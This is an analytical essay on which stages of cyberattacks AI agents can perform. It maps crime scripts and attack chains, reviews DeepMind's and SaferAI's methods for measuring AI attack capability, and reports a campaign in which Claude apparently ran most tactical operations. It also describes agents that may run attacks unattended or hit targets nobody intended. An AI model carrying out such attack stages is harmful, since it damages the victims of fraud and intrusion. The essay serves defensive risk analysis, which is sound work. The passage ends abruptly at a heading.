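# Which stages of a cyberattack AI agents can take over, and where humans still decide

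## Crime scripts, attack chains and human decisions

A computer intrusion is a series of tasks. Someone chooses a victim, gets tools and servers, finds a way into a network, moves around inside it, takes or damages something, and usually tries to profit without getting caught. AI agents are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. They have taken over some of these tasks, both in tests and in real attacks. Reports of such cases tend to say that the AI "ran" or "orchestrated" the attack, but readers can't tell from those verbs which tasks the AI did and which a person still did.

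The share of a cyberattack attributed to AI depends heavily on what one counts. In an article about a later breach of Mexican government systems, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of tactical operations autonomously in an espionage campaign against 30 targets. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Suppose an AI agent sends 1,000 commands to various computers and a person makes five choices, such as whom to attack and what to steal. By a count of actions, the agent did more than 99% of the work, yet without the person's choices nobody would have attacked that victim. The reported figure also covers only tactical operations, so it leaves out strategic choices.

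Identifying which parts of a cyberattack AI carried out requires a list of those parts. Network defenders and criminologists have each made such lists, for different reasons. The defenders' lists, called attack chains, describe what happens inside a network more precisely, while the criminologists' lists, called crime scripts, cover more of what happens before and after the intrusion.

### Crimes as scripts

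Criminologists took the idea of a script from research into how computers might understand stories. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people store their knowledge of everyday routines as scripts, much like those of plays. Their favorite example was the restaurant: the customer enters, waits for a table, gets a menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Someone who hears that a friend went out to dinner and left a poor tip assumes the friend ordered and ate, because the routine is familiar. The sequence matters because the earlier scenes make the later ones possible.

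Derek Cornish, then at the London School of Economics, applied the idea to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He worked in situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than address offenders' motives. Doing this well takes detailed knowledge of how people commit a particular crime, and for many crimes that knowledge was patchy, so people designing preventive measures focused on the few moments they knew something about, such as the choice of a target. Cornish wanted a procedure that would make analysts examine the whole course of the offense, including the dull parts.

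The procedure uses what Cornish called the universal script, a sequence of generalized scenes that an analyst fills in for a specific crime. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) lists nine of these scenes. Their names are awkward, but they are easier to follow when applied to a subway mugging, one of Cornish's examples.

| Scene | In a subway mugging |
|---|---|
| Preparation | The offenders meet and agree where to look for victims |
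| Entry | They go into the subway |
| Pre-condition | They travel to the chosen spot and wait |
| Instrumental pre-condition | They pick a passenger and a moment |
| Instrumental initiation | They close in |
| Instrumental actualization | They attack |
| Doing | They take the money or jewelry |
| Post-condition | They get away from the victim |
| Exit | They leave the subway |

Where a script ends depends on what the offender wants. In this example, Cornish left out the later scenes in which the muggers get rid of the jewelry and credit cards, though muggers gain little from stealing a necklace they can't sell.

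Each scene also has roles, props and a location. Props, such as a gun or a car, belong to a wider class that criminologists call facilitating conditions. These are the things a stage depends on, such as money, a stolen password or an unlocked door. If a condition is missing, the offender has to wait, improvise or give up. Analysts can therefore use a script for prevention by noting who has to be in each scene and what they need, then looking for something a defender could take away.

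Cornish's fullest example is "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale. It has at least five scenes (theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal), and different people often perform different scenes in complex crimes like this one. Police officers paid most attention to the disguise, because it bore directly on their job of identifying stolen vehicles. Accounts of intrusions are probably also shaped by what each observer's work lets them see. A company that defends networks sees what happens on networks, and a company that sells access to a language model sees what its customers type. Neither sees much of the decision to attack a hospital instead of a bank. Cornish claimed that the universal script exposes such omissions, because an analyst who has nothing to write under "preparation" knows that something is missing.

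Cornish also considered casting. A crime can happen only if the available people can fill its roles. When there are too few of them, either the same people take on several roles or the organizers settle for someone less suitable. Cornish was writing about local car thieves, but casting is probably where an AI agent fits most naturally into a crime script. The agent may fill a role that an offender would otherwise have had to recruit someone for or spend years learning.

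Hutchings and Pastrana applied the method to a fraud in which offenders pose as a partner in an online sexual encounter and charge the victim for pictures. They analysed 6,519 posts by 2,401 members of an underground forum, taken from threads that offered tutorials. They sorted the actions described in the tutorials into the nine scenes, classing learning techniques as preparation, for instance, and obtaining images as entry. For each scene, they also noted what the offenders found difficult, because existing difficulties are a good place to start looking for interventions.

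### The limits of scripts

The same study shows the limits of crime scripts. Analysts build them from recorded cases, using police files, court documents, interviews or offenders' own writing, so scripts miss crimes that nobody noticed. Offenders' writing can also be unreliable. Members of the forum accused one another of posting false tutorials, and Hutchings and Pastrana saw signs that members kept the most profitable methods to themselves. Public knowledge of AI-enabled attacks is even more selective, because much of it comes from the AI developers and security companies that happened to detect them.

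A script laid out as a single column also hides the branches. Cornish drew what he called a script permutator to show them. If each of the five scenes of ringing can go just two ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes from the theft to the sale. Most may never work, and experienced offenders settle on a few that do. But the others remain available when a defender blocks the usual route, so a script is a poor guide to what an offender will do next.

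Script analysis is more useful for some crimes than for others. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which presents a system that uses language models to detect scams, assumes that a fraudster who impersonates a prosecutor will follow a consistent conversational pattern, and cites earlier script research in support. In contrast, *Beyond the data set* (Henriksen and Keatley, 2026) examines cases in which someone abducts and kills a child. These cases seldom follow a clear statistical pattern, so script analysis has less to offer an investigator.

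Dehghanniri and Borrion (2021), in *Crime scripting*, reviewed more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018 and found that cybercrime was the most common subject. But cybercrime scripts also vary so widely in format and content that they are hard to compare meaningfully (Madarie et al., 2024). Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, criticize the script concept itself, calling its foundation in cognitive science "rather unclear" and too narrow for the research now based on it.

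Cornish offered the crime script as a metaphor to be judged by its usefulness, not as a theory of what goes on in an offender's head, so that last objection is not serious. An analyst can therefore divide an attack involving AI agents into scenes and ask who or what performed each, without taking a view on how a language model works inside.

### Attack chains

Network defenders came to the same idea from military planning. American targeting doctrine describes a "kill chain" of six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage, and calls it a chain because a failure at any one link interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, turned this around for the benefit of the defender. They worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and drew on its records of intrusions from 2004 to 2010. Their Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages:

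1. Reconnaissance: researching and selecting targets.
2. Weaponization: combining malicious software with a means of getting it to run.
3. Delivery: getting the combined package to the victim.
4. Exploitation: setting it off, through a software flaw or by fooling a user.
5. Installation: leaving something behind that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: opening a channel between the compromised machine and the intruder.
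7. Actions on objectives: doing what the intruder came for, most often stealing data.

An intruder has to get through all seven stages, so a defender who reliably blocks one has stopped the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same group over seven months. The first carried a previously unknown exploit (a way of abusing a software flaw) that the defenders had no protection against, but it failed because they blocked the delivery. Hutchins and colleagues argue that reinventing every stage each time is too much work for attackers, and that defenders can recognize them by whatever they reuse. This reuse also makes intrusions suitable for scripting.

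When the paper was written, an automated tool typically handled weaponization, so the use of software to perform a stage of an attack is not new. Command and control still depended on people. The groups that Hutchins and colleagues had in mind used software that a person had to operate, and once the channel was open the intruders had "hands on the keyboard" inside the victim's network. This set them apart from the viruses and worms of earlier years, which spread by themselves. *Intelligence Driven Defense*, Lockheed Martin's account of its approach, still calls human interaction the fuel of cyberthreats. An AI agent can now take the human operator's place. The seven stages still apply because each is defined by what it achieves, but they give an analyst no place to record whether a person or an AI agent carried them out.

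The other standard reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 to document how advanced groups of attackers behave inside Windows networks. The catalogue distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's goals (such as stealing account names and passwords), from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. As of October 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organizations' systems.

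MITRE's published list includes two tactics that come before the intrusion, reconnaissance and resource development (setting up whatever the operation will need). Others cover getting in, running malicious code, keeping a foothold, gaining higher permissions, learning the network's layout and moving through it. Tactics toward the end include collecting data, removing it, and "impact", which is damage or disruption. In April 2026, MITRE split hiding, previously a single tactic, into one tactic for blending in with normal activity and another for breaking the defender's security tools (*Updates*, 2026).

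The main difference from the Kill Chain is that the tactics have no fixed order. MITRE points out that an attacker's goals shift during an operation and that a given intrusion may not involve every tactic. This makes the catalogue well suited to describing AI agents, which often try something, fail and go back. It shares a weakness with crime scripts, though, because MITRE compiles it mainly from public reports of past incidents. The October 2026 release added techniques that involve AI and an entry for the AI-assisted breach in Mexico, but the catalogue still has gaps in its coverage of autonomy. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also disputes the common assumption that the range of techniques an attacker uses is a good measure of the danger.

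### What a crime script adds

Both attack chains include some choice of victim. Hutchins and colleagues treat target selection as one more piece of research within reconnaissance. In a crime script, it is a decision that someone makes for a reason, and that reason shapes the later steps. Cornish insisted that an analyst must know whether a car thief wants a fast drive or a vehicle to export, because the two crimes look alike only at the start. Similarly, a spy and an extortionist may break into a network in the same way, but the spy wants to stay unnoticed for years, whereas the extortionist eventually has to contact the victim.

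Similarly, MITRE's resource development tactic covers obtaining a server. A crime script would also cover who paid for it, who supplied it and what the supplier knew.

Attack chains hardly show the division of labor, though it often explains most of how profitable crime works. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, a systematic review, found that scripts of different online frauds had three elements in common: communicating with the victim, recruiting enablers, and using money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own bank accounts. The last two concern helpers, and no log file on the victim's network would show either of them.

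MITRE's main catalogue also leaves out how attackers get paid, which MITRE's own staff have acknowledged. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) presents a separate catalogue for financial fraud, made because the main one lacked some of what fraudsters do. It adds two tactics, "positioning", which covers what a fraudster does after gaining access to prepare the theft, and "monetization", which is the conversion of stolen assets into money the thief can use. Banks needed these because a fraudster who gets into an account but can't move the money has failed. Criminologists have also published a script of ransomware, a crime committed to obtain a payment.

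The last thing a crime script adds is avoiding arrest, which it places in the scenes after the main act. The hiding tactics in MITRE's catalogue are meant to keep defenders from noticing an intruder on the network. Keeping the police from identifying a person afterward involves different helpers and different points of failure.

Translating between the two kinds of list can obscure important distinctions. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides fraud and related cybercrime into planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. It matches these stages with categories of language-model misuse derived from MITRE's catalogue. Falsification and much of engagement both fall under "social engineering", which means manipulating people. This shared category obscures the difference between forging an identity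 and keeping up a conversation under it, which matters considerably to a victim and to anyone asking what the AI did.

### An example: business email compromise

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, has published a short crime script, written with AI in mind, for business email compromise. In this type of fraud, someone posing as a superior writes to a person who can authorize payments and asks for an urgent transfer. The script starts from an attempt on the author's small sports club. The sum was modest and the pretext reasonable, but the tone of the message was slightly off, which made the treasurer suspicious, and the fraud failed.

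The target's size caught the author's interest. A fraud of this kind requires finding the organization, working out whom to impersonate, and thinking of a pretext that fits. When people did this research by hand, it took time and was mostly worth doing only against larger businesses.

Steps 1 to 4 of Cisco Talos's script cover this groundwork, and the author thinks AI can automate all of it. AI can also do step 5, tailoring the message to the recipient. If so, a fraudster no longer has to pick a few rich victims and can profit from targeting many poor ones, including a sports club.

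The author gives AI no part from step 6 on. Step 6 is sending the messages, and at step 7 the victim decides whether to pay. The fraudster then has to launder the money before anyone finds out. A step without AI doesn't necessarily need a person, since ordinary software has sent bulk email for decades. But the decision to pay clearly stays with the victim, and people very likely still handle much of the money, since money mules appear regularly in scripts of online fraud.

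The author also looks for places in the script to intervene. Defenders could disrupt steps 1 to 4 by creating fake organizations, with only a public presence, for AI agents to find. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send these organizations a payment request, so anyone who does can be blocked, which also disrupts step 6. At step 5, the companies that run AI models might notice a customer who keeps researching organizations and drafting payment requests, though the author concedes that malicious requests are hard to tell from ordinary business. The author considers step 6 the most effective place to intervene, because email providers can limit or block an account that suddenly sends a lot of mail. At step 7, the defenses are conventional ones such as awareness of the scam, purchase orders that someone must verify, and a delay before money leaves the account.

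All this is reasoning about what AI could do. The post contains no measurements and does not establish that the fraudster who wrote to the sports club used AI. It still demonstrates the method well, partly because it is undramatic. AI would take over the research, which is the most tedious part of the job, and the measure the author rates highest, a limit on outgoing mail, has nothing to do with AI.

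### Human decision points

The treasurer's choice is a human decision point, a place in an operation where a person chooses, approves or supplies something before the operation goes on. If the treasurer had paid, the fraud would have continued. Victims' decisions matter a great deal for prevention, but an attack's autonomy depends on decisions on the offender's side. Somebody there decided to try small clubs, and somebody may have read the message and judged it good enough to send. Somebody also supplied an account to receive the money. That counts as a decision point even if it involved no deliberation, because the fraud could not have continued without the account.

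Decision points are easy to overlook when they come early. Cornish observed that offenders who repeatedly face the same choice stop making it afresh and adopt what he called a standing decision, such as always stealing one kind of car and never one with an alarm. An attacker can give an AI agent a standing decision as an instruction and then leave it to run unattended. A log of the attack would show no human intervention, even though a person had already decided which kinds of victim were acceptable, and that one decision covers many victims.

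The opposite error is also possible, because a log may show that a person approved every important step, but it can't show whether they read what they approved.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

AI can be involved in a stage to very different degrees, and four are worth separating.

| Degree | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Answers questions, drafts text or code | Carries out every step |
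| Executing under step-by-step direction | Carries out the step it has just received | Chooses each next step |
| Executing between approvals | Chooses and carries out a run of steps | Approves or redirects at certain points |
| Running unattended | Chooses and carries out steps until it finishes or fails | Sets it going, then directs and approves nothing |

One way to tell them apart is to ask when the attack would stop if the person walked away from the keyboard. If the AI was only advising, the attack would stop immediately. If the person was directing each step, it would stop after the current step. An agent that works between approvals would continue until it needed the next approval, and an unattended agent would carry on. By this test, an operation is unattended even if somebody is watching it, as long as it doesn't need that person's consent to continue.

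An attack can be "unattended" even if people built the system, paid for it, chose its targets and wrote its instructions. Worms ran without supervision long before language models existed, but they repeated what their authors had written into them. An AI agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found, which used to require a human operator.

Criminologists already have a coarser division. *Deviant Machines* (2026) cites a widely used primer that separates crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, and says that only crimes by AI raise special problems of agency and attribution. Nearly everything in the table is crime with AI, which includes both a fraudster who asks a chatbot to polish an email and a gang whose agent breaks into networks all night on the gang's instructions. The special problems arise when an agent attacks something that nobody meant it to attack. This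 could happen at any of the last three degrees, though it is easiest to imagine at the last.

The degree of autonomy can also differ between stages of the same attack. An extortion gang might, for example, use an agent that searches for poorly protected companies unattended but, once inside a network, has to ask before doing anything that might raise an alarm. One member of the gang then negotiates with the victim, using a chatbot's advice on the wording, and another launders the payment without AI. Calling the whole attack "autonomous" would describe the search but not the handling of the money, while "AI-assisted" would describe the negotiation but miss that nobody in the gang chose that particular victim.

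## Two designs for measuring AI attack ability stage by stage

AI developers usually test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. They run a few dozen and report the share solved. Like the label "autonomous" applied to a whole attack, that figure lumps together stages that may have little in common. An AI that solves half the challenges could be mediocre at every stage, or excellent at researching a target and very poor at breaking in.

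A separate score for each stage would help, but an AI that gets better at a stage that already took little time, skill or money makes little difference. Defenders also need to know whether AI has weakened a bottleneck, meaning a stage that takes so much time, skill or money that it limits how many attacks succeed. In March 2025, Google DeepMind published a design for finding this out, based on how much of these resources each stage takes. In December 2025, the risk-management organization SaferAI and outside collaborators published another, based on estimates of how likely each stage is to succeed.

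### Pricing an attack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could make expensive stages cheap. Finding a flaw that the software's own maker doesn't know about can take experts months, so mostly well-funded groups have been able to do it. If AI does part of the work, poorer groups can try, and rich ones can try more often. On this view, AI can be dangerous by doing a good human hacker's work for less money, even if it can't do anything new.

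In the DeepMind design, researchers would recalculate the cost of carrying out a set of typical cyberattacks as AI improves, much as statisticians measure inflation by repeatedly pricing a basket of goods.

The first step is to fill the basket. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. Many were modest, such as looking up published software flaws or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. From these and from records of past breaches, Rodriguez and colleagues picked seven types of attack:

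- phishing
- malware, which includes ransomware
- denial of service, which means flooding a service until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept other people's communications
- SQL injection, which abuses the way a website queries its database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw unknown to the software's maker

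They favored attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion could exaggerate AI's effect on attacks overall, just as a consumer price index made up of goods likely to get cheaper would exaggerate any fall in prices.

The second step is to find the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues listed candidates from breach reports, then checked the list with ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts looked at 13 famous attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the theft of customer data from Equifax. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a hacker of median skill at Google would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

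| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

If these shares are right, the same gain in skill can matter a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. An AI that halved the cost of weaponization would save an attacker about 18% of the total cost, while one that made installation free would save only 3%.

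However, each stage's share of the cost depends heavily on which attacks are included. The average cost of the last stage was $525,000, but it drops to $16,500 if one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, is excluded. The experts also estimated costs for some of the most damaging attacks on record. A small ransomware gang can rent its malicious software from a supplier, so weaponization probably takes up much less of its budget.

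The third step is to build tests for the bottlenecks. Ideally, these tests would show how much time AI saves, how much less skill the attacker needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task against other targets. The fourth step is to combine the results into what Rodriguez and colleagues call a cost differential score. The higher the score, the more the AI could change the economics of attacking.

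### Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025

For the first trial, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, which had kept them unpublished so that no AI could have seen them in training. Some involved finding and exploiting a flaw in a single machine, others evading detection, and others reaching a goal in a small simulated network. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

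The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often got the details of a command wrong or invented options that didn't exist, and when a standard approach failed, it tended to keep trying small variations of it. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Later models have made this result outdated.

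Gemini succeeded in 22% of the tests overall, but its success rate varied by skill. It was 40% for staying hidden, 30% for malware development, 11% for information gathering and 6% for exploiting flaws. These differences may reflect the format of the challenges as well as the difficulty of each stage. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Gemini did better at staying hidden because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

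The trial also didn't produce the cost differential score it was meant to. Rodriguez and colleagues published solve rates and a heat map of possible savings. Solve rates alone don't establish a saving, because solving a puzzle doesn't show that an attacker with this AI would finish the stage sooner or with less skilled people.

### From benchmark scores to yearly harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to fill that gap with expert judgment. They started from DeepMind's seven types of attack but objected that these don't describe whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is only one step. They therefore combined types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios. The simplest is an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments, and the most demanding is a leading state stealing weapons designs. In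 between are data theft using bought passwords, the sale of access to company networks, denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

Each scenario has its own risk model, built on one formula:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues calculated an attack's probability of success from the 14 tactics that MITRE's catalogue then contained. They kept the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack and multiplied their probabilities of success.

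To estimate how AI changes each number, they then used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) and BountyBench (flaws in real software). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and tied each number in the formula to one benchmark. They asked experts questions such as how many attackers there would be, or how often they would get in, if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence. Repeating the question for harder tasks produces a curve that relates benchmark performance to, for example, the number of attackers. A computer then draws random values from all the estimates many thousands of times to get a range for the yearly harm.

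Human experts made these estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. They used a Delphi study, in which experts first estimate separately, then discuss their reasons, then estimate again. With ten numbers to estimate and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates per round. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

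The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared with the humans'. Their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times theirs. The humans weren't obviously right. One gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for every task. The simulated experts sometimes expected less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too.

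### A ransomware gang and a small company

The attackers in this scenario are a gang of about ten people with around $1 million in resources. They are affiliates, who get their ransomware from a supplier in return for a share of the ransom. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees. The gang enters through a flaw in a web application, copies confidential files, encrypts the originals, and demands payment for restoring the files and for not publishing them.

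Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline without useful AI. They estimated that there were 700 affiliates worldwide and assumed that 200 were gangs of this size. They guessed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs.

The number of attempts was harder to estimate because gangs don't publish their failures. An estimate based on working time gave 150 attempts a year per gang, and one based on known successes gave 350. A third estimate, 400, assumed that a gang needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, giving the most weight to the estimate based on working time.

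The last two columns of the table below show the simulated experts' most likely values for the probabilities, for the best AI of October 2025 and for an AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks.

| Step | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Obtaining tools and servers | 100% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
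| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Learning the network's layout | 85% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collecting data | 90% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Command and control | 90% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
| Removing data | 85% | not re-estimated | not re-estimated |
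| Encrypting and disrupting | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Murray and colleagues saved effort by not asking about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. The probabilities in the first column multiply to 6.4%, so about one attempt in 16 succeeds.

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. If 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4% succeed, the baseline is 128 successful attacks at roughly $0.8 million each, or $102 million a year.

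In the simulation, the most likely yearly harm is $103 million with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million with an AI that solves every task. Both figures are peaks of very lopsided distributions, and such peaks can lie far below the average. For the 2025 AI, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is $9 million to $1.7 billion. The baseline is a simple product of best guesses, so the $1 million difference between it and the 2025 figure is not a sound estimate of the harm that AI added.

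A fairer comparison uses simple multiplication throughout. With the re-estimated steps from the table, the chance of success rises from 6.4% to about 10% and then 13%. The number of gangs rises from 10 to 12 and then 18, and attempts per gang from 200 to 215 and then 250. Damage per attack also rises a little. Yearly harm then rises to about $250 million and then $550 million. These totals are only a rough guide, since Murray and colleagues themselves call it statistically unsound to combine most likely values in this way. But they do show that the increase comes from multiplying several modest improvements, with no dramatic change in any one step.

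The same goes for the other scenarios, where none of the four factors consistently drives the increase. With the AI of 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the declines partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' failure to reproduce the wide uncertainty of the baseline, which lowered the averages. The second reason is unrelated to AI or attackers, so those two results deserve little weight. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of the exact numbers.

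### Costly steps that never fail

The two designs seem to conflict on the early stages. In DeepMind's survey, reconnaissance and weaponization used more than half of an attacker's resources. In the ransomware model, reconnaissance and obtaining tools already succeed 100% of the time, so AI can't raise their success rate.

The preparation stages take effort but seldom fail. A gang that scans the internet long enough will find a vulnerable company, and it will get malicious software if it keeps looking or pays enough. If AI reduces this effort, Murray and colleagues' design can only record the change as more attempts or a higher chance of success at later stages. An expert who thinks AI will mainly speed up research therefore has to express this through a question about attempts per year.

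DeepMind's design is better suited to this kind of gain because it records the saving at the stage where it occurs. It is less useful for estimating the resulting harm, since an attack that takes fewer resources may still fail, or nobody may want to attempt it. The ransomware model at least gives an estimate of harm. Its main value for now is probably that it states every number, so critics can replace the ones that look wrong.

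### Estimating stages separately

Both designs depend on splitting an attack into stages and then combining the results. DeepMind's adds up the costs of the stages, which works only if a change at one stage doesn't affect the others. Often it does. Better research on a target, for example, makes breaking in cheaper, so part of the saving appears at a stage where nobody used AI. Attackers will also presumably shift toward the methods that AI makes cheap, just as shoppers buy more of whatever gets cheaper. That shift in shopping is why a fixed basket of goods becomes a misleading measure of prices over time, and Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their basket for the same reason.

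The results also depend on the assumed cost of labor. Rodriguez and colleagues used $500,000 a year, while Murray and colleagues assume that a Russian cybersecurity professional earns about $30,000. At the lower wage, anything the attackers have to buy takes up a much larger share of the budget, so a stage that looked minor could turn out to be a bottleneck.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when success at one step is linked to success at another. Suppose half of all small companies are careless and half are careful, and that intruders always succeed at two particular steps against the careless ones and always fail against the careful ones. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance of getting through both is 50%, because the same companies are vulnerable at both steps. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues asked for conditional estimates,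 such as the chance of moving through the network given that the intruder has already gained higher permissions, which can be multiplied correctly. It is unclear whether experts can keep the condition in mind while also averaging over different victims and over the several times an intruder may repeat a step.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models treat their numbers as independent, and that this is "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Specifying every connection quickly becomes impractical, because ten numbers form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues capture some of the connections by tying several numbers to the same benchmark and by drawing all the values in each simulated run from one expert. But they treat each step as either a success or a failure,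 so a break-in that alerts the defenders counts the same as one that goes unnoticed.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) offers a network of causes, which includes the defenders' measures, as an alternative to a single chain of steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, the network can represent dependencies explicitly, but the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially as it gets more complex. It also can't easily represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

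### Benchmarks and real stages

The other assumption, that a benchmark score predicts success at a real stage, looks weaker. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues use performance on Cybench to represent skill at extortion, although Cybench contains no negotiation. They chose it because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and the quality of the encryption might affect the negotiations. They admit that neither benchmark is ideal here and that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either. Many of the human experts found it hard to generalize from the benchmark to this step. They pointed out that an AI that is strong at programming may no longer be equally strong at writing, because developers now train so heavily on technical tasks.

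The match is closer for breaking in, since BountyBench uses real flaws, but ranking the tasks by difficulty still causes a problem. The best AI that Murray and colleagues had results for had solved five of the BountyBench detection tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Their method needs a single difficulty level below which the AI can solve every task. To find one, they added up the five positions, got 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. That run was 14 tasks long. They therefore asked experts what attackers could do with a hypothetical AI that solves the 14 easiest tasks, though the actual AI had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

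Developers now acknowledge the limits of such tests fairly openly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives results on 50 capture-the-flag challenges but calls them "at best a proxy for real-world offensive operations", where the task is less clearly defined and defenders fight back. Jackson and colleagues likewise think benchmarks are most useful for showing that an ability exists, and they welcome more realistic tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

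Better tests would still leave the estimates unchecked. Actuaries can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no comparable record exists of attacks with and without AI, and it is getting harder to find attackers who don't use it. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, and some of them, including Murray, had worked on the nine risk models. Their paper reviews the method without repeating the estimates with new experts, so it is neither a replication nor an independent assessment. Since people close to the work are this cautious about validation, others have good reason to be cautious too.

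### The rest of the crime script

Both designs cover the first and last stages of a full crime script in little detail. DeepMind's experts estimated the cost of repeating known attacks, so the victim had already been chosen, and the last stage they considered was the theft or damage. Murray and colleagues go further, with scenarios that state what the attackers want and a formula that includes the number of gangs and how many victims pay. They also looked up the cost of laundering a cryptocurrency ransom, about 1 to 3% of the sum. But their model treats laundering and avoiding arrest only as small expenses, not as steps at which the crime can fail.

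The human experts' discussion suggests that this matters. Some thought that AI would bring in few new ransomware gangs, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, for instance, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. A gang also needs a name that victims recognize as a credible threat. Others questioned whether gangs would attack more often just because they could, since more attacks draw more police attention. Experts also said that whether victims pay often depends on company policy. A better score on a hacking benchmark doesn't obviously change any of these human decisions.

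The two designs also don't record who is in charge of a stage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes between uplift, where AI makes a human attacker more effective, and autonomy, where AI carries out the attack from start to finish. A stage could become 80% cheaper because one person with an AI assistant now does the work of five, or because an agent does nearly all of it unattended. The saving would be the same in DeepMind's accounts, and Murray and colleagues' formula would give the same yearly harm if the attacks were equally numerous and successful.

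## Simulated network intrusions at the UK AI Security Institute

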